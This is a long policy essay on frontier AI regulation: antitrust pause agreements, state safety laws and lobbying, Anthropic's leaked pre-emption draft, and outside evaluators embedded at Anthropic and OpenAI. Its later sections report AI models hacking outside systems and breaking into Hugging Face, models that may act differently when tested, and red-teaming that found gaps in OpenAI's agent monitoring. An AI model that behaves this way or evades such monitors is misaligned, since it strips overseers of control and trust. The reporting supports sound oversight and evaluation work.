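Suppose two developers each earn $4 billion a quarter from their current models, and each could release a better model at a cost of $1 billion. If only one does so, it takes $2 billion of business from the other, so it earns $5 billion and its rival earns $2 billion. If both release, neither wins customers and each earns $3 billion. Each developer earns more by releasing, regardless of what the other does, so both release. If they agree to wait, each earns $4 billion.

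This agreement protects the public if the new models are dangerous, but leaves customers without better models if they are safe. Each developer keeps an extra $1 billion in profit either way, so regulators need independent evidence of the danger. The Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research centre, suggests asking whether a collaboration is likely to harm consumers by restricting output, coordinating prices, excluding competitors or suppressing innovation. A pause restricts output by design, so its defenders have to show that it prevents a greater harm.

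Supporters of an exemption reply that current antitrust law also has drawbacks. A writer for Just Security argues that competition leaves developers less time to build safeguards, and that uncertainty about the law deters them from working together on security.

In July 2026 Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced a bill to create an exemption. Banks presented it as a defence against Chinese spying in Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (2026). But the bill's text, the U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), goes well beyond sharing information about spies. It would let companies agree to delay or limit the training, testing or release of AI to reduce certain serious risks, including biological weapons, loss of human control, and AI that improves itself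 in ways that create such dangers.

The companies would have to notify the head of the Justice Department's antitrust division in writing beforehand, describing the risk and the scope of the restriction. If sued, they would have to prove that they had acted in good faith and that safety was essentially their only purpose. The attorney general could ask a court to stop an agreement likely to increase the overall risk.

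These protections are serious but have gaps. The companies must give notice but don't need approval, and the bill sets no limit on how long a delay can last. The sponsors say in their summary that price-fixing, boycotts and dividing up markets would remain illegal, but the clause that lists these offences covers only the sharing of information, not agreements to delay. A court would probably still punish price-fixing disguised as a delay, because its purpose would not be safety. A boycott is a harder case because developers could agree not to serve a certain kind of customer, such as startups building their own models, and call this a limit on dangerous uses.

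*Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (Office of Senator Adam Schiff, 2026) lists both Google and the advocacy group Encode AI as supporters. This is the kind of alliance Yandle described, but it doesn't show that either supporter is insincere.

Limits on what companies share would make a cartel less likely. Companies can exchange jailbreaks, test methods, incident reports and evidence of theft without revealing much about their business. They have no safety reason to exchange prices, costs, customer lists or marketing plans. Release dates are harder to exclude, because an agreement to delay is partly about them. An official or independent body could collect each company's dates and test results in confidence, then tell the companies only whether they had met the agreed condition for waiting. The agreement could also expire unless the companies showed that the danger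 remained.

### Smaller developers' objections

Soon after Amodei's essay, Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of the Canadian developer Cohere, said that a "small group of companies in Silicon Valley" should not be in charge of making AI safe (The Canadian Press, *Silicon Valley shouldn’t self-regulate on AI safety, Cohere CEO says*, 2026). According to Mills, he also thought the proposals looked like a disguised anti-competitive scheme in which "market-dominant" companies would define the safety standards. Hanley and Rao likewise present the call for an exemption as a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026).

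Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial pressure makes the risks worse, but points out that Anthropic is winning the race whose pace Amodei wants to set. His argument doesn't depend on bad faith, because a sincere leader of that company could still misjudge which rules are fair to everyone else.

By itself, a pause among the leading developers would give Cohere time to catch up. The danger to Cohere is that the leaders would also agree on standards based on their own methods and persuade governments or large customers to require them. Suppose a standard made developers monitor how everyone uses their models. A company that runs its models on its own servers could comply, but one that publishes its model weights could not, because it can't see what people do with their copies. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI are reportedly planning a standards body,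 and Mills writes that critics think it could shut out open-source developers.

Cohere releases some of its models this way. Its co-founder Nick Frosst wrote that AI would otherwise become "another piece of tech oligarchy control", as quoted in BetaKit's *Cohere joins Silicon Valley heavyweights in call for open-source AI*. But the large developers don't all have the same interest. Cohere, OpenAI and Google signed a letter supporting open models, while Anthropic did not.

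Cohere stands to gain from weak standards, since its safety framework scored lowest in Stelling and colleagues' assessment. A strict standard would probably require more changes from Cohere than from Anthropic. Gomez may still be right that the leading companies shouldn't write the rules. Regulators could address much of his objection by writing the standards themselves and consulting smaller developers first.

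### What would show that safety is a pretext

If one developer is more careful than its rivals, almost any good safety rule will burden the rivals more. The fact that a measure benefits the company therefore does not prove that safety is a pretext. Better evidence would be a feature of the measure that helps the company compete but does nothing for safety.

A company might exempt itself from its own rule. Fable's classifiers react to the subject of a request, not the sender's safety record, so they hinder careful and careless developers alike, but Anthropic's own staff had used the underlying model extensively before launch. Anthropic could reply that its safeguards are better, but to support that claim it would need to let outsiders compare them with its rivals'. The Banks and Schiff bill is less open to this objection, because any two companies, including small ones, could use its exemption.

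A company might also reject an alternative that is just as safe but less harmful to competitors. Anthropic was setting up a programme to give vetted biologists access to abilities that it withheld from the public. It could make a similar offer to AI developers if an independent evaluator confirmed that their safeguards matched its own. If Anthropic refused without a good safety reason, its explanation for the limits would be hard to believe. Amodei's antitrust request counts slightly in his favour because he was willing to accept government mediation of the talks instead of a waiver.

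Secrecy is suspicious when it doesn't make anyone safer. Anthropic had a reason to hide exactly how its limits worked, but much less reason to leave them out of the launch announcement. But it disclosed them in the system card, which a company intent on covert sabotage would hardly have done.

The bill has a similar problem because it would make officials withhold every notice from the public. Customers and smaller developers might never learn that the leading companies had agreed to wait. Officials should keep a notice secret if it describes an unfixed weakness, but they could still publish the companies' names, the length of the delay and the general kind of risk without helping an attacker.

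## The fight over AI safety laws

The Banks and Schiff bill would let developers restrain themselves. Most AI safety bills would instead impose duties on them, so a company's lobbying shows which duties it is willing to accept. Most of the largest developers lobbied against the early bills. If the capture argument is right, they should have welcomed these bills, especially any parts that small rivals would struggle to afford.

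### Who supported which bill

California's SB 1047, which legislators debated in 2024, would have covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write safety protocols, hire outside auditors and be able to shut their models down. Google registered its position with the legislature as "Oppose Unless Amended", and Meta registered "Concerns". OpenAI argued that Congress should deal with the risks of such models, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz campaigned against the bill. Elon Musk endorsed it, although it would have covered xAI.

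Anthropic took a "Support If Amended" position on the bill. It wanted legislators to drop a planned state agency and to penalise developers mainly when a catastrophe happened, rather than for departing from prescribed precautions. Legislators made several of these changes. Anthropic then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but said it was not certain, and it never endorsed the bill. Newsom vetoed it that September, objecting that it covered only the largest and most expensive models when smaller ones could also be dangerous.

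A year later Newsom signed SB 53, a milder law. It requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and it protects whistleblowers. Anthropic endorsed it three weeks before he signed. OpenAI opposed it and asked California to treat developers as compliant if they had signed the European Code of Practice or a testing agreement with the federal government.

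New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Jack Clark, the Anthropic co-founder who led its policy work, complained that the bill's definitions were too broad and that its fines could endanger smaller companies. One of the bill's sponsors replied that he had written it to exclude small companies. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after cutting the fines and bringing it closer to SB 53, and both OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the result.

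| Measure | Positions | Changes sought | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California | Musk for; Google, OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz against; Meta concerned; Anthropic neutral in the end | Anthropic: no new agency, penalties mainly after harm. OpenAI: federal rules instead | Amended, then vetoed in September 2024 |
| SB 53, California | Anthropic for; OpenAI against; Meta mildly positive once it had passed | Anthropic: a stronger version, according to Amodei. OpenAI: credit for European or federal agreements | In force since January 2026 |
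| RAISE Act, New York | Trade groups representing Amazon, Google and Meta against; Anthropic critical at first | Anthropic: clearer definitions, smaller fines | Weakened and signed; takes effect in January 2027 |
| Federal override of state AI laws, 2025 | OpenAI, Google and Meta for; Anthropic against | Google: a light federal framework alongside it. Anthropic: a federal transparency law instead | Failed in Congress twice |

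Illinois went further in July 2026 with SB 315. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes it in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. Amodei says Anthropic played a key role in SB 53 and "other state laws", without naming the others. OpenAI had also changed its approach by then. In June 2026 it proposed a federal law that would have codified recent and pending state laws, including one it had opposed less than a year earlier.

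This record better fits the theory that companies offer voluntary measures and resist binding ones. It doesn't fit the theory that leading developers want regulation to raise their rivals' costs, because in 2024 the companies best able to afford compliance mostly resisted regulation, and the developer whose owner favoured SB 1047 was a newcomer. Anthropic is a partial exception to the first theory, since it asked for a weaker SB 1047 but then supported SB 53 when its largest competitors did not.

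### Who pays for compliance

SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its heaviest duties apply only if the developer and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. A smaller company that trains such a model has lighter duties, such as reporting serious incidents. The RAISE Act uses the same revenue threshold and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days under SB 53 (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026).

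Suppose complying with one of these laws costs $5 million a year. That would be 1% of revenue for a developer that earns $500 million, and 0.01% for one that earns $50 billion. The burden falls more heavily on the smaller company, as the capture argument predicts, but only among companies that are already large. The same cost would be 10% of revenue for a startup that earns $50 million, but the startup is exempt from most of it. In Salop and Scheffman's theory, exempting small rivals also removes most of the profit that a dominant firm could make from such a rule.

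SB 1047 was more open to the objection because it had no revenue test. A startup that had raised enough money for one very large training run, but had nothing to sell yet, would have had the same duties as Google. Many small companies that build products on Meta's published model weights also feared that the bill would make Meta stop publishing them. The later laws dealt with the first problem by adding the revenue test, and with the second by mainly requiring developers to publish documents and report incidents. Regulation therefore became easier on small developers between 2024 and 2026, the opposite of what the capture argument would predict. Audits like those in Illinois cost more than publishing a document, so a later law that extended them to small developers would be much stronger evidence of capture.

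Critics could still say that SB 53 gave Anthropic an advantage because it mostly required things the company already did. Anthropic had published a safety framework two years earlier, so it had to change little to comply. But OpenAI had published one in the same year and still opposed the law, so already having a framework did not automatically mean a company benefited from the law.

Anthropic lost goodwill in Washington by supporting regulation. David Sacks accused it of regulatory capture about two weeks after Newsom signed SB 53. A year later the Republican senator Bernie Moreno accused Amodei of "panic-inducing commentary" and asked how he could invite Americans to invest in a product that Amodei said might kill them (Stan, 2026, *‘Panic-inducing’: Bernie Moreno takes on Anthropic’s Dario Amodei*). In June 2026 Amodei explained why he had asked for so little, writing that transparency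 laws and similar measures "are not enough, but they have felt like all that was possible". This is believable for 2025, when Congress was considering whether to stop states from regulating AI at all.

### Overriding the states

The first attempt at pre-emption was a ten-year freeze on state AI regulation, which Republicans put in President Trump's 2025 budget bill. The Center for American Progress (2025) found that it would have blocked most AI laws in any state it applied to. According to CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency*, Amodei argued against the freeze in the New York Times and asked for federal transparency rules instead. The Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. *AI Federalism* (Bullock, 2025) describes a last-minute Republican attempt in November 2025 to add pre-emption to the annual defence bill, which Congress has to pass. That failed too, and Trump then signed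 an executive order meant to curtail state AI laws.

Supporters of pre-emption say that companies can't follow fifty sets of rules. *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* (Londono, 2026) argues that a patchwork of state laws is costly, confusing and self-defeating, and that any federal framework must replace it. The argument is strongest for laws that cover ordinary businesses, because a small company can't afford the legal help it would need to follow every state's rules. It is weaker for frontier safety laws, because they mainly affect companies with more than $500 million in revenue and the three states have copied a good deal from one another.

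Schneier on Security's *Against the Federal Moratorium on State-Level Regulation of AI* (2025) treats federal pre-emption of state AI laws as a way for AI companies to gain power, because they can tell Washington what they want while state representatives lose the ability to protect their voters. This accusation is better supported than the usual one about regulatory capture. OpenAI, Google and Meta wanted federal law to displace state law, OpenAI and Meta even without an adequate federal replacement. But talk of catastrophe did little to help them, since they mostly appealed to innovation and competition with China, and safety advocates opposed them.

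### Political spending

The largest political fund in this dispute also opposes state regulation. Leading the Future is a network of super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on elections but can't give money to candidates. It launched in August 2025 and has received more than $140 million. Its donors include Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the data company Palantir. BusinessGhana's *The race to regulate AI sparks shutdown* reports that the head of the network's advocacy arm confirmed it supports pre-empting state laws even without new federal protections specific to AI, because he thinks existing laws on fraud and product liability are enough. Meta has put tens of millions of dollars into each of its own two super PACs.

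By late October 2026, Leading the Future had spent about $35 million on that year's elections. Almost a quarter of that, $8.16 million, went to opposing one congressional candidate, Alex Bores, who had sponsored the RAISE Act in New York's assembly. Hochul had already signed the act into law, but the spending showed other legislators that they might face similar opposition if they sponsored such a law. The network also spent $259,000 supporting Jay Obernolte, the Republican co-author of the FRONTIER Act, which would regulate frontier developers but also override state safety laws.

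Brockman's donations are personal, so they don't prove what OpenAI wants. Still, OpenAI has endorsed federal safety legislation while its president has helped fund the main opposition to state safety laws. If OpenAI's endorsement is sincere, his donations work against at least part of what the company says it supports.

In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, part of a network that two former members of Congress founded to counter Leading the Future. The donation was a seventh of what its opponents had raised. It shows that Anthropic will pay to support its political position, but not why it holds that position, since a company that wanted to write its own rules would also support friendly candidates.

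Child safety is a clearer case of advocates giving cover to a developer's interests. In late 2025 the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media proposed a California ballot measure on AI chatbots, and OpenAI responded with a competing one. The two then agreed on a joint measure, which other advocates said would shield AI companies from liability. After OpenAI and Common Sense Media shelved the joint measure, a new group called the Parents & Kids Safe AI Coalition began asking child-safety organisations to endorse a list of policies. OpenAI had pledged $10 million to the coalition and, as of April 2026, was its only funder. Some of the organisations did not know how involved OpenAI was, and at least two left when they found out.

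This goes further than Yandle's bootleggers and Baptists, because the company with a financial interest paid for the moral campaign, and some of the campaigners did not know it. The policies were fairly uncontroversial, so they may have been good for children anyway. But this happened in a dispute over children's use of chatbots, so it is weak evidence about people who warn of catastrophic risks.

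### OpenAI's subpoenas

In August 2025, while California's legislature was considering SB 53, OpenAI had a sheriff's deputy deliver a subpoena to Nathan Calvin's home. Calvin was a lawyer at Encode, a three-person nonprofit that had helped sponsor the bill. Encode had also filed a brief supporting Musk's attempt to stop OpenAI's restructuring. OpenAI demanded, among other things, all of Encode's documents and communications about SB 53. It also subpoenaed at least six other nonprofits that had criticised it, including The Midas Project, a small group that monitors AI companies.

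OpenAI issued the subpoenas as part of its defence against Musk's lawsuit. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, said the company wanted to know whether Musk was behind the groups' campaigns. That was a reasonable question to ask Encode, which had supported Musk's case, but Encode said he did not fund it. Its messages to legislators about SB 53 also had little to do with whether OpenAI had broken its charitable promises to Musk. Calvin accused OpenAI of using the lawsuit to intimidate its critics. Joshua Achiam, a senior employee at OpenAI, wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great".

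The subpoenas are some evidence that the advocates had real influence, since a company would hardly pursue a group that didn't matter. The following month, Newsom signed SB 53, which Encode had worked for, over OpenAI's objections. But OpenAI may have been interested in the groups mainly because it suspected that Musk was behind them, in which case it feared his influence and not theirs. Sending a subpoena also costs a large company little, and answering one is expensive for three people, so OpenAI did not need to think Encode very powerful to send one.

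In June 2026, The Midas Project linked Leading the Future's advocacy arm to fake social media accounts, one of which posed as an extreme critic of AI. The advocacy arm said the accounts were not a core part of its strategy.

### Anthropic's leaked bill

Anthropic had been the main exception among developers on pre-emption. In June 2026 it told Congress not to block state rules without passing a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risks (Sunil, 2026, *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations*). On October 16 Politico reported that Anthropic had been quietly showing congressional offices a draft bill that would override state safety laws. The 37-page draft was marked as last edited on September 29, the day Amodei signed the White House accord.

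The draft contained real duties. *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* (Rijo, 2026) reports that it would have covered developers of any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold, with a separate test for companies with $500 million in revenue. The largest developers would have had to publish safety plans, report dangerous incidents within days and pay outside evaluators to examine their models every 180 days. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) found the draft better than the FRONTIER Act on security, on models that escape containment and on AI that automates AI research.

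The draft was weaker on enforcement. Evaluators would have registered with the Commerce Department but certified themselves. The department could never have set standards for them or for what counts as a safe model. Developers would have chosen and paid their own evaluators, though the payment could not depend on the result. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, whom Hashim quotes, predicted that evaluators would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point".

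An evaluator who found an imminent danger would have had 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department. To stop the model, the department would have had to persuade a federal court in Washington that the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The danger would also have had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The court would have decided every question without deferring to the department or the evaluators, and its first order could have lasted 45 days.

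In exchange, states would have lost their own rules on safety disclosure, incident reporting and evaluation, including SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. They would have kept their laws on children, privacy and consumer protection. The FRONTIER Act would override much the same laws, but Anthropic's draft would also have stopped state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk.

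Calvin wrote that the draft made him "viscerally angry". He pointed out that it directed the court to consider how a halt would harm the developer, its users and the public, but not how the public might suffer if the model stayed available. He concluded that the bill would probably make it even harder to get a court order against a frontier model. Several states were close to passing stronger laws, so Congress might have left the public less protected by passing this bill than by passing nothing.

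### Anthropic's explanation

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, answered the critics within days. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him at length. Cimino said Anthropic wrote the draft because policymakers had asked what the proposals it published in June would look like as a bill. He said pre-emption should be "narrow, even scalpel-like", but some members of Congress would not support a safety law without it. He also said that the damage threshold came from Californian law, and that the court's role was meant to prevent abuse, because the power to halt a model is "substantial".

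Anthropic had good reason to worry about abuse, since the government had forced it to withdraw Fable four months earlier. But by Cimino's own account, the draft would have left in place the export control powers that officials had used to do that. It would have limited only a new, more orderly power. Mowshowitz suggested letting officials halt a model first and giving the developer a quick hearing afterwards, since some AI disasters might be irreversible. That would also guard against abuse, and would be much safer if the danger were real.

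The parts of the draft that protected developers most added nothing to safety. Cimino's argument about abuse might justify a demanding court, but not one that weighs only one side's harms, or a rule that officials may never set standards for evaluators. These provisions look more like an attempt by a large developer to get a federal law it could accept, and to be rid of state laws that might become stricter, than a plan to hurt competitors, since they would have helped OpenAI and Google as much as Anthropic.

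Anthropic promised to revise the pre-emption clause to make clear that states could set standards for evaluators and regulate a developer's ability to shut a model down. Outside advocates deserve most of the credit, since the company had been circulating the earlier wording to the people who would write the law and changed course only after the advocates attacked it. Their criticism changed what Anthropic asked for, but not what it trained, released or spent.

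### Calvin's list and Amodei's

Calvin then asked more broadly what kind of company Anthropic was, and listed nine things that troubled him. Four concerned the speed of its work: a team designing its own chips, deals for $500 billion in computing power, heavy internal spending on speeding up AI research, and Claude's leading role in 26% of AI development tasks. Two were the rewritten scaling policy and the weaker compliance framework. The others were the draft bill, a remark that "you can't do safety from second place", and a letter to Congress in which Anthropic attributed Claude's hacking of outside systems to a misconfiguration rather than misaligned goals. Anthropic later retreated from the letter.

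Amodei replied publicly and in detail. He thanked Calvin for his investigative work and wrote that something would be wrong if a company of Anthropic's size did not face harsh criticism almost every day. He called the first four items ordinary business, defended the two policies, and accepted that Anthropic could have handled the rest better. He then gave his own list of decisions from the past year that he said had cost the company commercially:

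- supporting SB 53 when regulation was unpopular
- strict biological safeguards
- the delay of Mythos
- his June essay on policy
- the refusal of the Pentagon's terms
- support for chip export controls
- refusing to sell to companies based in China
- detailed reports on its models and their risks
- giving 5% of its shares to a public benefit fund.

Amodei conceded that a critic could find an ulterior motive for each of these actions. Mowshowitz agreed that they had cost Anthropic a substantial amount, but thought that in several cases other considerations had left it little choice. The costs also vary widely. The Pentagon refusal put billions of dollars at risk, while the export controls cost Anthropic little and hinder its Chinese competitors.

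The two lists also cover different things. Almost everything on Amodei's list is about how Anthropic releases models, whom it sells them to, or what it says to governments, while Calvin's first four items are about how quickly Anthropic builds more powerful models. Nothing on Amodei's list made Anthropic train a smaller model or start training later, so a reader could accept every item and still share Calvin's main worry.

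### After the midterm elections

On November 30 Amodei published an essay setting out principles for legislation that differed sharply from the draft his company had been showing Congress two months earlier. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, calls the power to stop a training run the most far-reaching idea in the essay. Amodei also proposed a legal limit on how quickly developers may use AI to improve AI.

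| | Leaked draft, September 2026 | Amodei's principles, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who could stop a model | A federal court, if the Commerce Department persuaded it | A qualified government agency, through a defined process |
| What they could stop | Release or use | Release, or training inside the company |
| On what grounds | An imminent risk of mass casualties or $1 billion in damage | Dangerous capabilities without matching safeguards |
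| State safety laws | Mostly overridden | Free to go further in most areas |

Amodei wrote that federal law should be primarily a floor and not a ceiling, and recalled that he had opposed the 2025 freeze. The criticism in October probably influenced him, but the elections had also changed the politics. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and will take control in January. Anthropic had included pre-emption partly to win over members who would not vote for a safety law without it, and that looks less useful now that those members are likely to have less power. Amodei therefore gave up less by changing his position in November than he would have in September. If Anthropic shows Congress a new draft, the pre-emption clause in it will be better evidence of what the company wants than his statement is.

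Congress has several proposals for a frontier safety law but has not yet passed one. In June 2026, Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan published a 269-page draft that proposed twice-yearly audits of leading developers and a three-year freeze on state laws about AI development. House Democrats rejected it within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). In Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), a safety group said the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act in July.

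Senate negotiators from both parties drafted a bill that would make developers legally responsible for taking reasonable care, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws, according to Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Gold (2026), in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, considered the bill the most likely route to a law in 2026 but found the negotiators divided over how far it should go.

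Senate Democrats are preparing a comprehensive bill for the new Congress. Its stricter parts may get little industry support. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes the reception of Amodei's proposals outside Anthropic as chilly. Any bill would also need President Trump's signature, or enough votes to override his veto. Until a federal bill becomes law, binding safety rules in the United States will come mainly from the states. New York's and Illinois's laws take effect on January 1.

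## Outside evaluators inside the companies

The FRONTIER Act, Anthropic's leaked draft and the White House accord all rely on outsiders to check what developers say about their own models. A few small organisations already do this at the developers' invitation. The best known is METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, which split off from the Alignment Research Center in 2023. It tests how much AI models can do without human help and reviews developers' reports on the dangers of their models.

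METR took no payment from Anthropic for an eleven-week assessment in 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), but Anthropic gave it free tokens, which METR used mostly to analyse data. METR reported commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, so it doesn't depend on fees from the companies it examines, though it still relies on them for access to their records and staff.

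### From final tests to embedded staff

Until recently, outsiders often tested only the finished version of a model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why this isn't enough. A model that works against its developer could do damage inside the company long before release. Much of the risk also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of a model, and evaluators can't assess those by testing the model alone. Models may also recognise a test and behave differently during it. The break-in at Hugging Face happened during development, so a test of the final version could not have caught the problem in time.

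METR's access to AI companies grew. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared unredacted drafts of its argument that the risk of sabotage by its models was very low. In early 2026 four companies joined a pilot in which METR assessed risks from their internal use of AI. In March a METR employee spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in Anthropic's systems for monitoring its own AI agents.

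In September, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving evaluators ongoing, "employee-like" access. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Altman promised the same for OpenAI on September 12, in response to Anthropic's pledge. This is better evidence for the race to the top that Amodei describes than his recollections about hiring, because a rival publicly matched a specific promise within two weeks. But the break-in had also put OpenAI under pressure to show that it was acting.

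### Anthropic's terms

On October 15, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR had started work under the new arrangement. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees received company equipment and workspace. According to 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (2026), they can use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk assessment team.

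*Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) explains that METR publishes its own conclusions and Anthropic can't veto them. Anthropic can still require METR to redact some sensitive information, so METR may be able to publish a verdict but not the evidence for it.

No law obliges Anthropic to keep the evaluators. A month before the announcement, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argued that METR had no authority over Anthropic that the company could not revoke. Anthropic could presumably end the arrangement, much as it withdrew its promise to pause, if it was willing to accept the embarrassment. METR's right to publish would add to that embarrassment, but it does not entitle METR to stay.

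Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic says evaluators should not hold equity in a company they evaluate, or depend on it financially or operationally.

### What METR found at Anthropic

On October 20, METR published its review of Anthropic's claims about misalignment (AI pursuing goals its developer did not intend). Anthropic had argued that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. This reason for thinking the risk is low weakens as models become more capable.

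METR also called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and was not confident that its own methods would have detected a higher risk. METR saw examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, and these led it to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

METR's access also exposed a difference between Anthropic's public and private accounts of how much AI was speeding up its research. In August, Anthropic said publicly that the speed-up was significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two, thought this more likely too high than too low, and considered a factor above two plausible. From figures in the private version, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's indicators implied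 a factor of 1.97.

The difference mattered because a doubling was the threshold in Anthropic's scaling policy. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought the models had plausibly already crossed the threshold. Anthropic's public wording was defensible, but it made the company sound further from the threshold than its private estimate implied.

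METR published its own estimate on November 5. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff had worked at Anthropic since August 12, where they held about fifteen interviews and examined data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. A pace 1.3 or 3 times the old one would not have surprised METR.

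On the main measure, an index that combines results from many tests, the scores of Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The true uncertainty is wider, because other analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other developers' models lowered the ratio to 1.4, possibly because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the later rise.

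METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. If the causes add together, AI contributes 0.8 of the extra year's progress Anthropic now makes each year, and without AI the company would be moving at about 1.2 times its old pace. METR gave little weight to informal polls in which employees said, on average, that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. This is a small sign that METR did not simply repeat what it heard inside the company.

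Outsiders can check little of this because Anthropic redacted what METR called "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for Anthropic's scaling policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Anthropic's reason is sensible if faster AI development is dangerous, but the redactions also protect its lead, and readers can't tell which purpose a particular redaction served.

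METR's assessment may have hastened the two disclosures about the threshold in Anthropic's prospectus. The first came four days after METR's work inside the company ended on October 29, and the second came five days after METR published. But Anthropic had to inform investors anyway, and McCandlish said many of METR's conclusions matched his own. Any effect METR had was on what Anthropic disclosed, not on what it built.

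### What changed at OpenAI

OpenAI is a clearer test of influence because it changed its practices after outsiders examined them. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes a three-week exercise that began on July 21. Rein, of METR, and Kaufman, of Redwood Research, could read OpenAI's internal code and documents, and they interviewed about a dozen of its researchers and engineers. They found gaps in the system that monitors the company's AI agents for misbehaviour, and gave OpenAI a 61-page report that remains internal.

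OpenAI has since said it fixed all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, though METR has not checked this, according to Reuters' *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system* (2026). OpenAI has also widened its monitoring, and said in *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026) that it monitors every reinforcement learning run and every evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. This extension is important because the models that broke into Hugging Face were being tested at the time.

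The review probably caused only part of this. Rein and Kaufman examined the monitoring system as it stood on or before July 21 and did not evaluate changes that OpenAI was already making, so OpenAI had started improving its defences before it had their findings. The Hugging Face break-in is a more likely reason for those early changes, because any company whose models had attacked another business would have strong commercial reasons to watch them more closely.

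Rein and Kaufman found flaws that were new to OpenAI, so the company would probably have taken longer to fix at least some of them without the review. They may also have persuaded OpenAI to extend its monitoring more than it had planned. OpenAI's plans from before July 21 would show whether they did, if the company published them. Monitoring every run uses computing power and staff time, but outsiders don't know how much.

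This is good evidence that evaluators can improve a developer's safeguards, and a company has little reason to resist this kind of influence. Fixing a flaw costs much less than giving up a training run, and OpenAI's staff presumably wanted a monitoring system that worked.

### OpenAI's narrower pilot

OpenAI let in more outside evaluators in November, in a pilot with four organisations, but on tighter terms than Altman had promised. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. It has also provisionally agreed to assess OpenAI's monitoring again, which could show whether the repairs worked. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says six of its staff will spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert human control. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week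 review of OpenAI's own tests for problems such as deception.

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, criticised the limits on outside evaluators' access to OpenAI in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). None of the evaluators can read the company's internal Slack messages. Von Arx said employees help evaluators find their blind spots, but only two of the four organisations seemed free to talk to employees at all. If an employee OpenAI has not pre-approved contacts Apollo's team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before they can discuss anything of substance.

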